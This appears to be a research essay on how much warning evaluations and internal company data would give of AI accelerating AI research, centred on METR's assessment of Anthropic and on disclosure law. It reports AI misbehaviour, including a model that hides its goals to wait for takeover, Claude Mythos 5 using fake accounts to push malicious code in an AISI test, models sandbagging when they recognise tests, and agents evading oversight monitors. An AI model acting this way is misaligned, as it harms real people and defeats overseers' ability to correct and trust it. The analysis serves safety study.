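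Gradualists such as Christiano can reply that a weaker version of each danger still comes first. An AI that can break into a small company's network should come before one that can shut down a power grid, and the first break-ins would be hard to miss. This argument is sound about the order of events, but it provides little evidence about how long each stage would last.

AI is not yet good at designing tests, so for now it speeds this work up less than it speeds up the building of models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new evaluations for METR's update of 20 November, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar",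 while models a year ago were "clearly below" it, so AI may soon help a good deal with testing. If it made all research ten times as fast, including research on tests, a warning of five weeks might be worth as much as a year's warning is today.

### Whether similar systems would fail alike

The gradualist reply also depends on people being able to see the weaker versions fail. This is doubtful when an AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend, because a capable AI might hide those goals.

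Some alignment researchers expect the most advanced AI systems to be very similar, because a company trains one model and runs a huge number of copies, competitors imitate its methods, and each model helps build the next. If one of these systems is secretly misaligned, most of the others probably are too, and in much the same way. A lone misaligned system might recklessly try to seize power early because it expects its developer to replace it with a system that has other goals. That reason to act early disappears if the replacement will share its goals, so the system can wait.

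Dangerous capabilities could be noticed late even if they improve gradually. If an AI became good at deceiving people and at judging its chances of success before it could cause a catastrophe, it would make no failed attempts, so the first attempt anyone saw would be one that succeeded.

Other researchers find this unconvincing. Systems built with the same algorithms can still end up with different goals, since companies train them further on different data for different jobs. A system that deceives people about its long-term plans would presumably also deceive them about small things, where it has less reason to wait. Many warnings also don't depend on when the AI chooses to act. A system might be too incompetent to hide what it is doing, or researchers might demonstrate the problem in a laboratory.

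Events so far support the second group's view. In a 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. The failure was serious, but testers saw it long before any AI was capable of a takeover.

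This evidence can't include failures that a model hid. But if AI systems really are so alike, a failure in one is also a warning about the others. Similarity could therefore make early failures both rarer and more informative.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

If a dangerous ability appears all at once, there are no weaker versions to serve as a warning. In 2022, many abilities seemed to appear this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On three-digit addition, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose sharply.

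Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in response, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the scoring made abilities seem to emerge suddenly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under just two metrics. Neither gave partial credit, so an answer that was wrong by one digit scored the same as nonsense. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic by how close the answer was to the correct one, the sudden jump mostly disappeared and performance improved steadily with model size.

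The effect is easy to reproduce with some invented numbers. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps, all of which must work, and a model has the same chance of success at each. Its chance of completing the attack is the chance per step, multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A tester who gives the first model ten tries and counts only completed attacks will probably see none, and may conclude that the model can't carry one out. Counting the completed steps as well would show that it is close to being able to. Real models can notice and correct their mistakes, so the actual curve would be different, but a small improvement per step can still have a large effect on the overall success rate.

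Schaeffer and colleagues were largely right that all-or-nothing scores produce the sudden jumps in measured ability, but their result is only partly reassuring. Some real harms are all-or-nothing too: the owner of a hacked network cares about whether the attack worked. Smooth progress underneath gives warning only if somebody knows in advance which quantity to follow, which is obvious for three-digit addition but not for something like a plan to escape human control.

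Later work has not settled the matter. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues measured how well models predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their text prediction reached a certain level, even with metrics that gave partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). When they trained small models specifically on a task, the ability appeared earlier. This sometimes let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it.

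METR's time horizon has a related problem. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time, and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. Doublings that look equal on a chart can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Difficulty might also level off among tasks that take people months, and the time horizon of a model that reached that range could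 then grow very quickly. The tests contain too few tasks of that length to check this.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with better prompting, tools or training. To keep this gap small, METR first gives the model a set of practice tasks, picks the software through which it will use its tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. After the test, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. A mistake at any of these steps makes the model look weaker than it is.

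Even careful testers will miss some of what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues measured such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques they surveyed raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Testers with ten days and five tasks would have to anticipate what everyone using the model will discover over the next year. They may also have much less computing power than the developer, which can run many copies of the model on one problem.

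The gap comes off the warning before speed does. In the earlier example, the danger appeared to be 12 months away. If better tools are worth six months of progress, it is really only six months away:

**warning time = (12 months − elicitation gap) ÷ pace of progress**

At 2x this leaves three months, and at 10x about 18 days. If the gap were worth 12 months, there would be no warning, because the capability would already exist in a model that had passed its tests, and somebody would only have to find it. A company can restrict access to such a model, but it can't take back the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

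### Tests that models max out

When a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The interval for Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November, had run from under 2 hours to over 20. In a note on the method's limitations, a METR researcher (2026) stressed that the organization intends those error bars to be taken seriously.

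Mythos Preview's time horizon was estimated at between 8.5 and 55 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI takes nearly ten months to get from 8.5 hours to 55, so the uncertainty about what Mythos Preview could already do was longer than the six-month warning at 2x.

The remedy is to write harder tasks, but the cost rises with their length. METR's method requires skilled people to do each task to measure how long it takes. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people per task, the timing alone would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Those tasks would already be too short, since Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that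 takes a person about a week.

If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, test tasks have to get about ten times as long each year to keep up. A year from now they would need to be around 400 hours long, and timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Long tasks are also less informative. As a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained. It depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and knowledge of the project, which are hard to include in a test.

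METR tried to get around these problems in its November update. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, as well as open-ended ones that require judgment. They concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Most of the human completion times are estimates, since timing people would have taken too long. Models still do worse than people on the judgment tasks, for example at scoring philosophical arguments, but there are too few of these tasks to tell how quickly models are catching up. Weak tests of judgment are a problem because skills such as choosing a research direction may be the last thing that holds back fully automated AI research.

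### Proxies for real harm

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, so testers use substitutes such as written questions about laboratory work. For hacking, they may use an exercise on a simulated network. These tests can overstate or understate the danger. A simulated network may have nobody defending it, which can make the exercise too easy. But a real attacker brings their own skills and tools, and can keep working for longer than the test allows.

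The substitutes also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, which it describes as concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained AI in these subjects, partly because the answers are easy to check, so the speedup may not extend to others. A government that sees AI progress quickly in programming learns a fair amount about the risk of cyberattacks, but much less about the risk of biological weapons.

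Most of the faults described so far make AI look less capable than it is, but tests can also make it look more capable. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, because scores are too high or the test setting is too different from the real one. METR reports a similar problem with its own tasks, which are "cleaner" than most paid work. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

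*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the size of this overstatement, using data OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs on work their own employees give it. Naam finds that models can handle real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam finds that the gap has grown since June.

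The comparison is rough. Naam derives the higher figures from the models' scores on the Epoch index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion rather than from METR's tests. Critics also object that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead. But OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so a time horizon of a week does not mean that AI can replace an employee for a week.

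This is good evidence against the shortest forecasts for automated AI research, because that research requires reliable work on messy problems. It is less reassuring about misuse. An assistant that succeeds one time in fifty is useless in an office, but a criminal can use the same model against thousands of targets and needs only a few successes. The 80% figure is therefore too strict for judging misuse, and a test that counts rare successes measures the danger better.

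### Models that recognise tests

Everything above assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but recent models can often tell a test from other use. In work summarized in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment, which look for bad behaviour, and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

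A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only during the test. It might also underperform on a test of a dangerous capability, and the low score would look just like a lack of ability. This underperformance differs from the ordinary elicitation gap, which testers can narrow with more time and better tools. The problem probably gets worse as models improve, because a more capable model is better at spotting what is odd about a test.

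The British test of Mythos 5 shows how hard such results are to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognized the test. If they recognized the test, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they are also more dangerous. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the real internet, which was its standard practice at the time, and this affected real people. AISI no longer gives models this access by default. That change was sensible, but a simulated internet gives a model more chances to notice that its environment isn't real.

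Anthropic acknowledges most of these problems in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists among the limitations of its analysis that those capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is not an independent test of the models. But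 it suggests that a reassuring result from these methods is weak evidence of safety.

The evidence is weak partly because the field is young. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra says it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

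Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk to be low mainly because of the limits on what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the models' good intentions. That reason will stop holding as capabilities grow, and if AI is improving at twice the historical pace, it will stop holding in half the time. Models have also begun to reach the top scores on the tests that would reveal this change, and to recognise them as tests.

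## Detecting acceleration inside an AI company

Outside testers usually get a model shortly before its release. By then its developer may have been using it for weeks or months, partly to build the next one. If AI began to accelerate its own development, the earliest signs would be in the company's own records of how fast its unreleased models improve, how much of the research AI does, and how its staff spend their time.

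Public data can miss acceleration inside an AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a chart of Anthropic's models. Someone who looked only at the released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear when the unreleased models are included. Some of these models may never be released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions one that the company calls Model 2 and has no plans to release.

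### What to measure

Several internal measures could reveal a takeoff early, though each can mislead:

| Indicator | What it would do in a takeoff | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work done by AI | Rise toward 100% | AI may take the easy work and leave the part that holds everything up |
| Algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability) | Improve faster and faster | Gains in small training runs may not carry over to large ones |
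| Split of research spending between compute and staff | Shift toward compute | It also shifts when chips become more expensive |
| How researchers spend their time | Shift from writing code to directing and checking AI agents | People can be busy with AI without getting more done |
| Oversight incidents, in which AI agents evade or overstep controls | Become more frequent or more serious | Better monitoring also finds more of them |

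The share of work done by AI is evidence of automation, and algorithmic efficiency shows whether that automation speeds up research. A company could automate most of its coding and still progress no faster than before because its researchers were waiting for chips.

Companies often publish figures about output, which is easier to count than progress. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large gain in ability, but the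 task is close to ideal for AI because a computer can time every attempt.

Better evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI and compares the times. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20% slower. It began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results became unreliable. More and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They are probably the people AI helps most, so the experiment understated the benefit. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. This kind of experiment gets harder to run as AI gets more useful, which is a serious flaw in a way to detect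 acceleration.

Counts of oversight incidents depend on how well a company monitors itself, so a low count may mean that its agents are well behaved or that its monitoring is poor. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not notice that its filters against bioweapons requests were not running on 133 million chats with contractors. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems.

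### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic is the best-documented case, partly because it has let outsiders look. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026 and contains a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

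1. The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A company can meet the first condition by *expecting* the faster pace, so the threshold can work as an early warning. But the fastest sustained rate is a stricter standard than an average of earlier years. Anthropic judges whether the threshold has been met and has considerable discretion in doing so.

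The company's most quoted internal figure is the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to follow this kind of measure, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute.

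The 26% is hard to convert into a speed-up. Suppose it means work that used to take 26% of the staff's time. If AI now did that work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be much larger, because AI also helps with the work that people still lead. It could be smaller if the automated work was mostly routine work that had never delayed research. The trend is more alarming than the level, and the AI Futures Project extrapolated it as one of the methods behind its forecast for 2027.

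Anthropic also publishes risk reports. The February 2026 report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report and agreed in May, but found the evidence in it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had come in since the model's release, including its own tests.

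The possibility that Anthropic had overlooked became the main issue within months. Its next report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The company rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's notes on the document, described the company as noticeably less confident in that rating because the models had reached the top scores on its best tests.

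The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

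The public statement may well have been true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the threshold was some way off, when the company's own central estimate was almost at it. METR's November review found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

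The next public warning came from Anthropic's share prospectus, which the company amended on 2 November to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and again on 10 November to say that it had. Anthropic based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the second amendment, the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

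Anthropic's public position went from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months. Some of that change was probably real acceleration, but the private August report suggests that the company had been close to the threshold all along. Oddly, the clearest statement came in a document for investors. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks to its business, whereas the policy that contains the threshold is voluntary.

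### METR's assessment

Between the two amendments, METR published its own findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

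Their public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team compared how fast scores have grown since October 2025 with the earlier rate. For its overall judgment, it measured the earlier rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
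| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

A 1.9x speedup would mean that Anthropic made as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in about 23 months at its earlier rate. A 1.1x speedup would leave almost no acceleration to explain, so whether there was a meaningful acceleration depends largely on how one analyses the scores.

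METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent pace look faster than it was and mean that 1.9x is too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

All of these figures concern well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower. However, models score near the maximum on some of the benchmarks, so the index might understate the pace of progress.

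METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI assistance, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the original pace. Those other causes probably accounted for a larger share in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

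The team found no bottleneck that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. It also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that it soon might. These findings are consistent with both an early stage of the feedback loop and one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. A shortage of chips for experiments might not show until AI produced far more ideas than the company could test.

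METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticized a company's redactions. These conflicts are real, but they would not all bias METR toward a high estimate. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, but the company's public report had given a lower figure than METR did.

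### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Cotra argues that if AI doubles the overall pace, its effect on researchers must be much larger than a doubling, perhaps tenfold. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

Researchers control only part of the progress in capabilities, which comes from both more training compute and better software. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so software has to supply all of the extra progress. If each used to contribute half and the overall pace doubles, compute still contributes 0.5, so software has to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a speedup of about 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the pace is uncertain and AI may not explain all of the speedup.

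Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

**speed of software progress = c × (labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½**

If experiment compute grows only at its old rate, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software, which is 4 to 9 times. The equal weights matter a lot here. Ho and Whitfill's guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending would leave labour with a weight of one-third, and labour would then have to rise by the cube:

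| Weight of labour | Labour speed-up for 2x software | Labour speed-up for 3x software |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8x | 5.2x |
| One-half (Cotra) | 4x | 9x |
| One-third | 8x | 27x |

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies kept a steady pace by adding staff and compute as ideas got harder to find. To hold a faster pace, research effort has to grow faster too, and since hiring and compute growth have not sped up to match, AI has to supply the difference. In a hypothetical case where staff and experiment compute each double every year, holding software progress at two to three times its old speed would require the uplift from AI to multiply by 4 to 16 each year. After three months, the required uplift would have risen from 4–9x to about 6–18x. Cotra's own figure, after several months of acceleration, is about 10x, though substantially more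 or less is plausible.

A tenfold uplift in this sense achieves more than having ten times the staff, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. It is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models speed up their work by about 12x, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and other reasonable inputs to the calculation could have given 5 or 25. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted the claim to mean that the company would be just as happy if its technical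 staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, and judged this very unlikely to be true.

The calculation also works in reverse. With equal weights throughout, a 4x labour speed-up would double software progress and raise the overall pace to 1.5x. Someone who doesn't believe Anthropic's researchers have sped up tenfold has reason to suspect that METR's 2x is too high, or that something besides AI caused more of it.

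In Cotra's model, extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute. In the stricter of Whitfill and Wu's two versions, it can't, so no speed-up of labour would have doubled the pace. If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, that version looks wrong, at least so far. AI might also have helped by reducing the compute that experiments need, an effect the model does not separate from labour.

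Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This argument depends on whether the uplift keeps growing faster than ideas get harder to find, so it is subject to all the uncertainty about r. The calculation is more useful for interpreting a company's current progress. If overall progress has only doubled, AI may already have transformed the work there.

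### What the redactions withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also largely missing.

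According to METR, Anthropic wanted to keep confidential details from other developers, who could use them to speed up their own work. This is a respectable reason, because a competitor that learned which methods had worked could catch up sooner, and a race between two accelerating companies would leave governments even less time. It is also a convenient reason, since the information is commercially valuable. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival, though a single figure for yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would probably help less than a description of the methods behind them.

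Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. But because it is redacted, other experts can't try to interpret it better, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

One indicator, how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, was missing for a different reason. METR had planned to check it, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic lists compute allocation among the three things it thinks the public should be able to follow.

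### What the law requires

METR learned what it did only because Anthropic invited it in. Three sets of rules cover some of the same topics, but all focus on catastrophic risks and incidents rather than the pace of research.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest on internal use. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around their oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more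 likely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing severe risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's development. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model when they put it on the market and also report serious incidents.

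None of these rules requires a company to disclose that its research has doubled in speed. A doubling doesn't count as an incident because nothing has gone wrong. A Californian risk assessment could mention it, but the developer decides how to assess the risk and what to put in the summary, and the law keeps these summaries out of public records. Anthropic's public report in August shows how much the wording of a summary can leave out. Three months between summaries is also a long time when research is accelerating.

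Many of the other duties begin only when a model is released. SB 53 requires a public report on a model when its developer makes it available to others, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. The European rules apply to models on the EU market, and the AI Act exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether a model that helps to build the next commercial model is "essential" in this sense. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, who examined how American and European rules treat internal use, identify this kind of ambiguity as one gap. They also point out that one-time assessments miss systems that keep changing, and that regulators depend on companies for the information needed to notice a problem.

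Anthropic plans to go further voluntarily by embedding evaluators from several organizations and giving them about as much access as its own risk teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures like those in its August snapshot. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has also supported having independent evaluators with employee-level access. Such evaluators would notice an acceleration much sooner than a government that reads quarterly summaries. However, a company that invites them can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR.

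Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report and, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, to subpoena Anthropic for the rest. A standing requirement to give a government office the unredacted figures in confidence would make this disclosure routine. It would also largely answer the objection that disclosure helps competitors, if the office could keep the figures secret. The office would also need staff who could interpret the figures, which METR's team found difficult even after eleven weeks inside the company.

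## Warning shots and fire alarms

METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and produced an estimate with wide error bars, and few politicians will ever study it. Many people in AI policy expect governments to act only when something goes visibly wrong. They call such an event a warning shot, or sometimes a fire alarm, but the two terms mean different things, and the difference affects how much anyone can hope an accident will achieve.

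A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. A fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is socially acceptable. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) People may learn nothing new about the danger from a fire alarm, but they find out that they can react without looking foolish.

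An event can be a warning shot without being a fire alarm, and vice versa. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony about an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This was a warning shot, since many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks adequately. But a failed attack on one waterworks is unlikely to make everyone feel free to act. Grace (2021) gives an example that fits the opposite case, the physicist Stephen Hawking saying that AI is a problem. Researchers learned nothing about AI from this, but anyone who was already worried could now cite him. Grace thinks Hawking's statement was arguably more like a fire alarm than the AlphaGo program's victories over the best human Go players, although those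 victories were much better evidence about AI.

### The smoke experiment

The idea of a fire alarm in this sense comes from a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors sat with them and ignored it. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. In five of the groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

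If the three students in a group had acted independently, each with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of them would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). Eight groups is a small sample, but the result with the actors was similar. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees only calm faces, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

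Eliezer Yudkowsky based a 2017 essay on this experiment. He pointed out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm rings, because nobody will think them cowardly for it. He argued that people who see smoke hold back mostly because they fear others will disagree with them, and much less because they doubt there is a fire.

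### Yudkowsky's case that no alarm will come

Yudkowsky argued that there will never be a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly everything people can. He expected impressive results along the way, but thought people would always be able to argue about what each one meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought.

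Experts are not much help in predicting a breakthrough, because it can look decades away until shortly before it happens. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Three years before Enrico Fermi oversaw a uranium chain reaction, he was 90% confident that one was impossible. People outside the leading team know even less, yet the team's knowledge determines when the breakthrough happens. Anthropic's redaction of figures on its own acceleration is a recent example of this gap in knowledge.

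Researchers also tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels. Yudkowsky estimated that in 2017 a single graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But companies pay their best researchers to work on whatever is still hard, so their work will keep feeling hard until AGI is built. Some leading scientists had named signs that would convince them that AGI was near, such as seeing how to build it with the tools they had, or finding an AI's conversation truly intelligent. Yudkowsky objected that these signs would appear only when AGI was about to exist or already did.

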